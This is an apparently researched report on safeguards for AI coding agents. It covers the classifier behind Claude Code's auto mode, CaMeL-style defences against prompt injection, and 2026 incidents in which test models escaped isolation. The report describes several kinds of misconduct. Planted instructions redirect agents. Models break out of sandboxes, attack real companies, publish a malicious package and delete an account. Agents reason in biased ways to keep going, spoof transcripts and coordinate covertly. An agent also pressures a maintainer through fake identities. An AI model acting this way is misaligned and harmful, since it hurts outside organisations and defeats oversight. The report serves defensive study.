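Auto mode is mainly a triggered block, since an action runs if the classifier finds nothing wrong with it. A dangerous action can therefore run if the classifier doesn't recognise the danger. Several default blocks remain. For example, Claude Code denies an action if the classifier gives no verdict, as when a server times out.

The user's consent can also release a block. When an action matches a rule for dangerous actions, the classifier should block it unless the user has specifically asked for it. For example, the user has to name the branch when permitting a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. The permission normally covers one action. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, consent doesn't release the block in auto mode, so the user has to switch modes or run the command personally.

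Claude Code has a separate default block for some deletions. For instance, before running a command that would delete the user's home folder, it asks the user in the terminal and denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. According to the documentation, this check can miss some commands.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. The limit stops an agent from trying one variation after another until something gets through. If no user is present, the action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

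### Fewer interruptions, more misses

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarm rate, real actions | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
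| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms from about one action in 12 to one in 250, but it also let through roughly five more of the 52 overeager actions. Anthropic could have avoided those extra misses by leaving out the second stage, but the classifier would then have interrupted the agent's work about twenty times as often.

The 17% figure comes from nine misses in a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only overeager actions that somebody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on the others.

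In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes), and the agent tries to force-push. The classifier treats the cleanup request as permission for the force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one earlier action as permission for a similar one. These are false releases, much like the one in Haiku, where Karpathy's familiar name lifted the block on answering. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

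*Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, also found that the user's words strongly affect the classifier's verdicts. The study had the agent propose particular tool calls and recorded whether auto mode allowed them. Auto mode denied some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, but allowed every call presented to it when the same instruction was in the user's message. This is reasonable if the user wrote and understood the message, but a user who pastes in a stranger's instructions may consent without meaning to.

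### A test with 1,053 people

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how many dangerous actions people would catch on their own. Anthropic paid a research company to recruit 1,053 professional testers for what looked like a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

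The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 commands (143 − 6) and neither blocked the other 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
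| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. Presumably, some commands were harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

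Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline supports Anthropic's account of approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers may have had little reason to read closely. They were working in an environment set up for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a database were deleted. They also lacked the knowledge developers have of their own projects, such as which server real customers depend on. Knowing that they were being evaluated might have made them more careful, but they didn't know that the study was about permission prompts.

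The study therefore shows that a prompt gives little protection when the person answering it isn't paying attention. It doesn't show how many dangerous commands a developer would catch by reading every prompt on a project they care about. Such a developer would have to catch more than 83% of overeager actions to do better than the March classifier, and nobody has measured whether careful reviewers do. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

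The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who rejected every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of harmless commands that the testers rejected or that the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

Evidence from real work agrees with the tester study but has its own weaknesses. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have differed in their projects and habits. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, which are presumably much riskier than ordinary ones.

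### Requests with unclear limits

An independent test in April 2026 produced much worse results for the classifier. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but often left its limits unclear. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster that also runs other people's jobs with similar names. The other tasks involved deleting old branches or stored files and restarting faulty services. For each request, the researchers specified in advance which items the agent was allowed to act on.

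The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false alarm rate of 20%.

| | Unauthorised actions | Let through | Authorised actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits inside the project | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 (0%) |
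| Actions sent to the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

The first row shows what happens when an action never reaches the classifier. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the list instead, which auto mode allows without a review. The agent was using the tool it had available, not trying to evade the check.

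This arrangement made the gap look larger than it would be in many projects, where editing a local file doesn't delete anything in a remote store. But some teams control their servers through files in the project, so an edit can have serious effects once another program acts on it. Anthropic has since added a rule against committing or sharing changes that would expose secrets when they run. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), which used auto mode for comparison, still found that permitted edits in the project folder skip the classifier.

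The classifier also did poorly on the actions it received, blocking 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones. A block therefore gave almost no indication that an action was unauthorised. More than half of the false alarms came from restarting services, though Ji and colleagues note that the agent inflated the count by retrying blocked restarts one by one. The broader weakness probably comes from missing information. To know that a job belongs to someone else, the classifier would need the list of jobs that the agent had read, which Anthropic withholds to protect against hidden instructions.

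The 81% and 17% figures are compatible because they come from different situations. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They used only one model, ran each request once and had another model label the actions. Its labels matched a human's in 44 of the 50 cases checked. The results are also for the classifier as it was in April. Even so, the test covers the situation in which users most need help, when they haven't noticed that their request is ambiguous.

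### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can look for whatever the classifier fails to recognise. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. It also improved on attacks that had been withheld from Anthropic, so the gain didn't come only from patching known examples.

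Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which material an agent reads contains instructions meant to redirect it. It made 720 attempts on each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. The attackers had also optimised them against an older model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, asked for more independent confirmation. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts. Rehberger says Anthropic replied that auto mode relies on a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

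### How other coding agents start

Three other coding agents still leave at least some risky actions for a person to decide by default. Codex, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described it in June 2026, runs commands in a sandbox that normally allows changes only in the project folder and has no network access. It asks the user before going beyond those limits. The lack of network access is safety by absence, because if the sandbox holds, a harmful command can't send data out even when nobody notices it. Users can have a second model answer the requests, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the sandbox's limits stay the same. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests, that model approved 99.1% of real requests and caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. Docker's agent runs read-only tools freely and asks about everything else, according to Docker's *Permissions*,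 and it has an optional mode for unattended work that denies whatever it can't identify as safe. Mistral's agent allows file edits by default and asks about most shell commands, according to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*. If Mistral's optional classifier reaches no verdict, the agent asks the user, whereas Claude Code denies the action.

### One click or one wrong verdict

In manual mode, an action that needs approval doesn't run until the user approves it. In unattended runs, Claude Code denies such actions. Auto mode also denies an action when the classifier gives no verdict. But it allows any action the classifier doesn't flag as dangerous, and it allows most edits inside the project without a verdict.

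One careless click can make manual mode unsafe, and the tester study suggests that such clicks are common. A broad allow rule is worse because it removes the prompt for every later command that matches it. One misread remark can make auto mode unsafe. The user can also lose a safeguard without doing anything. If the user tells the agent not to publish its changes, the classifier treats that as a reason to block publishing. But in a long session, Claude Code shortens the record of the conversation to save space, and the instruction may be lost. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

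Users notice quickly when either mode blocks too much. Auto mode shows a notification for each action the classifier blocks and keeps a list of recent ones. A wrongly allowed action produces no notice. In manual mode the command at least appeared on screen first, but in auto mode the first sign may be the damage. If the classifier began to allow everything, it would fail silently, because most users would notice only fewer interruptions. Anthropic could detect this by running known dangerous actions through the classifier. Reviewing flagged sessions also helps, but in Anthropic's study this covered only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

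Manual mode takes up the user's attention and slows the agent down. If 1 in 1,000 actions needing approval is dangerous, a user has to read 999 harmless prompts to catch each dangerous one, and can't leave the agent to work alone. At the March false alarm rate, auto mode would block about four of those 999 harmless actions, and the agent would usually find another way without involving the user. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though the teams that adopted it may have differed in other ways. The time saved matters less where one mistake could destroy something irreplaceable. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode.

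## CaMeL: an agent whose actions outside text cannot choose

Claude Code's auto mode hides web pages and other outside text from its classifier but not from the agent, so a prompt injection can still influence which actions the agent attempts. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

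### A planner, a reader and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 design, which divides the agent's work between two language models. The *planner* reads the user's request and writes a complete program, in a restricted form of Python, before the agent opens any outside material. The *reader* extracts facts from that material, but it has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a date. The planner never receives these values; its program refers to them by variable names.

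An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It tags each value with where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, a short piece of code called a rule checks the call and the tags, then allows or denies the call.

### Sending Bob a document

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces the paper's main example. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner writes a program with roughly these steps:

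1. Find the latest meeting notes.
2. Have the reader extract the document's name from the notes.
3. Have the reader extract Bob's address, accepting only an email address.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Send it to that address.

An attacker might add a line to the notes telling AI assistants to forward the user's recent emails to a stranger. An ordinary agent might obey, but in CaMeL the planner has finished the program before the interpreter opens the notes, and no step in the program forwards emails. The reader might try to obey, but it has no tools. This is safety by absence, because nothing connects the text of the notes to the choice of actions.

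The attacker could instead write that Bob has a new address, which the attacker controls. The reader then returns a valid email address, and the interpreter runs the five planned steps and sends the document to the attacker. Willison's original design had this flaw. Keeping the planner away from the notes cannot fix it, because the program treats a true address and a false one alike, so a rule has to stop the email.

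Suppose the rule allows an email only if the user supplied the address or the recipient may already read the contents. To apply it, the interpreter has to work out who may read the document. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual method for a value *z* derived from *x* and *y*:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

Only people who may read both *x* and *y* may read *z*. The fetched document depends on both the stored file and the notes, which supplied its name. Suppose the user, Bob and Carol may read the notes, while the user, Bob and Dan may read the file. The agent can then send the document only to the user or Bob.

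| What the reader extracts | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| Bob's address and the right document, which he may read | allows the email |
| Bob's address and the right document, which he may not yet read | blocks it or asks the user |
| the attacker's address and the right document | blocks it or asks the user |
| Bob's address and the wrong document, which he may read | allows the email |

The rule stops the false address even if nothing has identified it as false. But it can also hold up the honest request, and it lets through a mistake that stays within Bob's existing access.

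### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, Slack, banking and travel tasks. It also includes instructions planted in the material the agent reads. In the latest version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to make a payment following the instructions in a document, which the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews that included the attacker's text, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack. Neither attack made the agent depart from its program.

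CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and found that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence.

Other researchers have found larger drops in task completion. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL with adapted software, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks and found that turning on the rules blocked every attack but halved the number of tasks completed, to 18 of 48 attempts. The models and software differed from the original test, so these results don't refute the 77% figure, but they suggest that task completion depends heavily on the setup and the rules.

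Garby and colleagues also separated the attacks that the fixed program should stop from those that require a rule to stop. The banking tests combine 16 tasks with 9 attacks, making 144 pairs. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a step that the program for the user's task would not normally contain. In the other 47, the program already contains the steps the attacker needs, as when the notes give a false address.

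With the rules off, two attacks in the group of 97 still succeeded. The user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named. This let outside text choose the agent's actions, which CaMeL is meant to prevent.

AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to show how much CaMeL adds to the best models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on each of five models in a version of the benchmark with several cooperating agents. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large public test.

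### What the guarantee assumes

CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add a tool call to the program. The text can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs, and it can corrupt an answer. For example, if the user asks for a summary of the notes, a planted line can make the summary false without any tool call breaking a rule.

The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. A user who pastes a stranger's instructions into the request passes them straight to the planner. Kolluri and colleagues add that designs of this kind depend on a trustworthy planner and trustworthy tools. They also depend on correctly tagged sources and adequate rules.

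The interpreter must also track every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so the interpreter doesn't tag the variable as secret. The rules then treat the variable as public, even though its value reveals that the balance is high.

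Retries can also leak secrets. CaMeL can rerun a program after a failure, and whether a rule blocks an attempt may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about it. In principle, 20 attempts could single out one balance from about a million possibilities (2²⁰). A planner working honestly for the user is unlikely to write such a program, so a missing rule is probably the greater danger.

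Garby and colleagues responded by building an interpreter with computer-checked proofs of its security. An agent using it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its rules on. Programs run in the interpreter can explicitly mark outside data as trusted, which some tasks require. Both successful attacks exploited this feature in a task that told the agent to follow payment instructions in a file.

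### When the next step depends on the text

Some requests are hard to turn into a program in advance. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of asking an agent to run software tests and fix whatever fails. The right fix depends on the error log, and each fix changes the next log.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without rules, so rules caused none of the drop. Most failures occurred because the model had to finalize the program before seeing the data.

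Some researchers accept this loss in exchange for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper of the same name whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

Another reply is to plan for more possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance.

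The extra branches also give an attacker more to exploit. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program had a branch for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. It is hard to write a rule to prevent this because the same click can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another.

Microsoft's FIDES relaxes the separation by letting its planner read outside text. After that, any consequential action that breaks a rule needs a person's approval. For those actions, FIDES relies on a default block instead of absence.

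*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) lets a planner revise its plan without reading free text. When a helper agent fails, it chooses a reason from a fixed list, and the planner receives only that reason. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 35.0% for an undefended system. Most of the successful attacks came through the helpers' results, which Kaer did not check in its basic form.

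A system called TACIT drops the separation and lets its model read everything. A checker rejects any code that could send protected data to the wrong place. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that TACIT stopped every AgentDojo attack except one involving quoted hotel reviews, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. But its protection depends entirely on the checker and its rules.

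### Writing the rules

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that people have to write CaMeL's rules and update them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is wary of any system that asks ordinary users to think about such rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that rules are harder to write for agents than for an operating system, because an operating system has a fixed list of actions, whereas an agent can visit any web address and combine its tools in endless ways. Existing methods for turning plain-language wishes into rules usually rely on a language model whose output nobody has validated.

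CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, makes some mistakes easier to catch. It converts the planner's program into a map of possible states and searches every path for rule violations before the program runs. For example, a security team may require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program leaves out that step, CaMeLoT finds the path that breaks the rule and prompts the planner to repair the program. In Nikolaou and colleagues' work, a language model can also derive requirements from the user's request, but it may misunderstand the request.

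### Asking the user about exceptions

When a rule blocks a call, the agent can ask the user to approve it, which brings back the problem of approval fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with an agent that asks about every consequential action. On AgentDojo, an agent of that kind using OpenAI's o3-mini needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19. The share of tasks completed without any approval was 24% for that agent and 50% for FIDES.

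Their own system, Prudentia, raised that share to 59% by giving the planner the rules so that it could avoid breaking them. Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action, but a careless approval then allows all ten.

The scope of the user's approval also matters. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof checker to analyse 25 small example agents. In one, the user approves a reply, but the approval permits whatever email the agent sends next. A planted instruction can make the agent send private data under that approval before it sends the reply. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the monitor blocks the private data. An attacker who can time the agent's steps might still learn whether the data matches the reply.

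### Passing text between agents

Two agents that each use CaMeL can be unsafe together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent fetched data about job applicants from a database, a second summarised it and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The second agent put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the third. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and included the email to the outsider in its program.

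An extension called multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter keeps outside text out of the instruction channel. None of the 949 attacks succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any of the five models, whereas a few succeeded against separate CaMeL agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Absent by construction, blocked by rule

A tool call that the planner left out of the program does not run, whatever the outside text contains. Whether a call in the program runs by default depends on the rules. Under the rule in Bob's example, an address from the notes stays blocked unless it is on the list of permitted readers or the user approves it. Without any rules, as in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the interpreter runs every call the program reaches.

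The agent can still send a document to a false address if a rule is missing or a tag is wrong, for example if a developer marks a shared folder as trusted although strangers can write to it. Outside text can also determine actions again if a user tells the agent to obey a file, or if one agent passes outside text to another as an instruction.

Users notice when a rule blocks an email they wanted to send, but they probably won't notice a missing rule, because the agent runs the expected steps and reports that it has sent Bob the document. A developer can look for missing rules by planting false addresses in test notes. Keeping the interpreter's tags also lets the developer trace a suspicious address to its source later. Neither check would reveal a false summary.

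CaMeL needs extra computing and someone to write its rules, and it fails some tasks that an ordinary agent would complete. It loses the most tasks when the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do, but can complete just as many as an ordinary agent when the steps are known in advance. In tests where agents posted comments or upvoted posts on simulated websites, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. It also completed at least as many tasks as an undefended agent, which was often confused by planted instructions.

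## The 2026 test incidents: isolation that was assumed

In some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, safety depended on the models having no internet access. Nobody had checked this absence, whereas CaMeL's interpreter enforces the one it relies on. Anthropic told the models that they had no access, but they did, and in four incidents in 2026 they broke into the systems of real organisations.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Before releasing a model, developers use these exercises to learn what an attacker could do with it. A company called Irregular built the environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies left the environments connected to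 the internet, and neither knew.

### Four exercises that reached real systems

In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer solve the exercise. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also took control of an outside organisation's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

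In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its fictional target and came across a real company with almost the same name, which it attacked every time. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that examine new packages, so the package probably did not harm ordinary users. But one company's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

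In the other incident, an unreleased research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an outside company's system. It stopped when it later recognised the name of a real company.

### Months without an alarm

Anthropic looked for these incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23 and halted its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three of the four incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access. It reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing its report on July 30,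 and neither had noticed anything.

The earliest of these three dated from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. The research model's written reasoning mentions June 2026, which suggests its case went unnoticed for eight weeks or less. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package almost at once, but Anthropic learned of the run only when it searched its records.

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months because the first review had missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. It disclosed the fourth incident on September 9.

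Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find events as rare as the three incidents in the first review, which involved 6 of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of those 6, and Anthropic would have had to review roughly 15,000 runs for a 50% chance.

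### One safeguard removed because of another

Anthropic releases its models with classifiers that block cyberattacks. It switched them off for the exercises, which measured how well a model could attack a fictional company, because they would have blocked the exercises too. When Anthropic later ran three versions of the classifiers on the transcripts, they triggered on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens.

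Removing the classifiers is reasonable if the environment is sealed, because an attack on a fictional company harms nobody. But it changes how many things have to go wrong. Suppose that 1 environment in 100 has an open connection by mistake, and that a classifier would miss 1 attack in 20. If the two faults are independent, both safeguards fail together in

1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000

of cases. Without the classifier, an open connection is enough, and the figure rises to 1 in 100. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knew the first one because nobody had checked the connections. Kletz's principle that a plant can't leak what it doesn't have helps only if someone has looked in the tank.

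The mistaken belief that the test environment was isolated probably weakened other safeguards as well. Anthropic set no limits in the prompt on where the models could look for the flag, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to intervene. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

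Telling the models "You do not have internet access" may even have made them more dangerous. If that description is false, a model has a reason to treat any real system it finds as part of the simulation. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to give an instruction instead, in the form "You should not access the internet", which still applies when someone has left a connection open.

In September, Anthropic reported how its other safeguards would have handled the three incidents from the first review. The table includes Claude Code's auto mode and an *offline monitor*, which reads transcripts after the event.

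| Model | Turns the cyber classifiers flagged | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Actions the offline monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | over 40% | 66% | about 1% |
| Opus 4.7 | over 40% | 55% | about 50% during the attack |
| Research model | over 40% | 7% | some, but only because the model itself mentioned the harm |

The cyber classifiers can end a session after a single flagged turn, so they would have stopped all three attacks. Auto mode did badly on the research model, possibly because its instructions permit capture-the-flag exercises and the attack looked like one.

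The offline monitor missed Mythos 5's behavior because it read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50% of the actions. This supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier. Monitoring matters most when the model is wrong about its situation, and a monitor that relies on the model's account fails in those cases.

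### Operational failure or misaligned behaviour

The models still had their safety training, so once the connection was open, their restraint was the only safeguard left. Anthropic's two reports differ on how badly that restraint failed.

In July, the company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in the model's own aims or conduct. It had told the models to attack, told them that they had no internet access, and then connected them to the internet. It thought the models' belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable. It was also somewhat optimistic because the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

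In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. Its new analysis found that the models showed *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

Part of the evidence for bias comes from fresh copies of Mythos 5 that read each result from the run separately. They judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the run. At one point Mythos 5 acknowledged in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be wrong, and in the next step it decided that the internet was probably simulated.

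Anthropic also replayed the run from the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, with or without those signs. Telling the model unambiguously that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, although in 22% of the replays it then looked for a simulated way to publish. So the model's belief that the internet was real changed its actions only when it was nearly certain.

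Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Being more aware that the company was real would not have helped the model, because it never checked whether it had permission to access the site.

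The replays also weaken the case for the optimism expressed in July about the research model. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in some of the other replays, but its restraint in the original run could have been luck. The researchers got much better results by adding a command for abandoning a broken exercise without penalty, which the model used every time within four turns of losing its target.

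These experiments have limits. Each replay starts from a transcript that already contains the model's earlier choices, which may make it more likely to continue. Anthropic relied heavily on other language models to classify the results. It also examined the models' internal activity for signs that they privately doubted the simulation, but found only weak, inconclusive signs. The evidence that the models discounted what they saw is much stronger than any evidence that they were being dishonest.

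If July's account were complete, developers could solve the problem by isolating their test environments and verifying the isolation. Outside evidence partly supports that account. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company, also during an Irregular test where internet access had been left open by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the problem as one with the evaluation supply chain, since every Anthropic case came from the same partner.

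September's account implies that sealing the environments is necessary but does not change the models' tendencies, and a model could find an open connection somewhere else. Anthropic tested for these tendencies in simulated programming and data tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, so the tendency was not confined to hacking exercises. The newer Mythos 5.1 never tried. But in simulated capture-the-flag exercises, Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these tests, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

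The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and that its models should behave well when isolation fails. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but it does not appear to have published its findings by early December. METR's October report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is a separate, lighter review based only on a document that Anthropic wrote in August.

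### A broken sandbox and a deliberate connection

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's test environment was isolated at first, but the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Checking for an open connection before the test would have found nothing wrong, because the models created the opening themselves. Such isolation provides safety by absence only while the sandbox can contain the model, and a developer testing a new model for hacking ability doesn't yet know how strong the sandbox needs to be.

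METR investigated that case on site at OpenAI for six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, which summarises METR's August report, about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Their apparent aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so reading transcripts afterwards may not be a reliable way to detect such incidents.

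The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. Like Anthropic, it had switched off the cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

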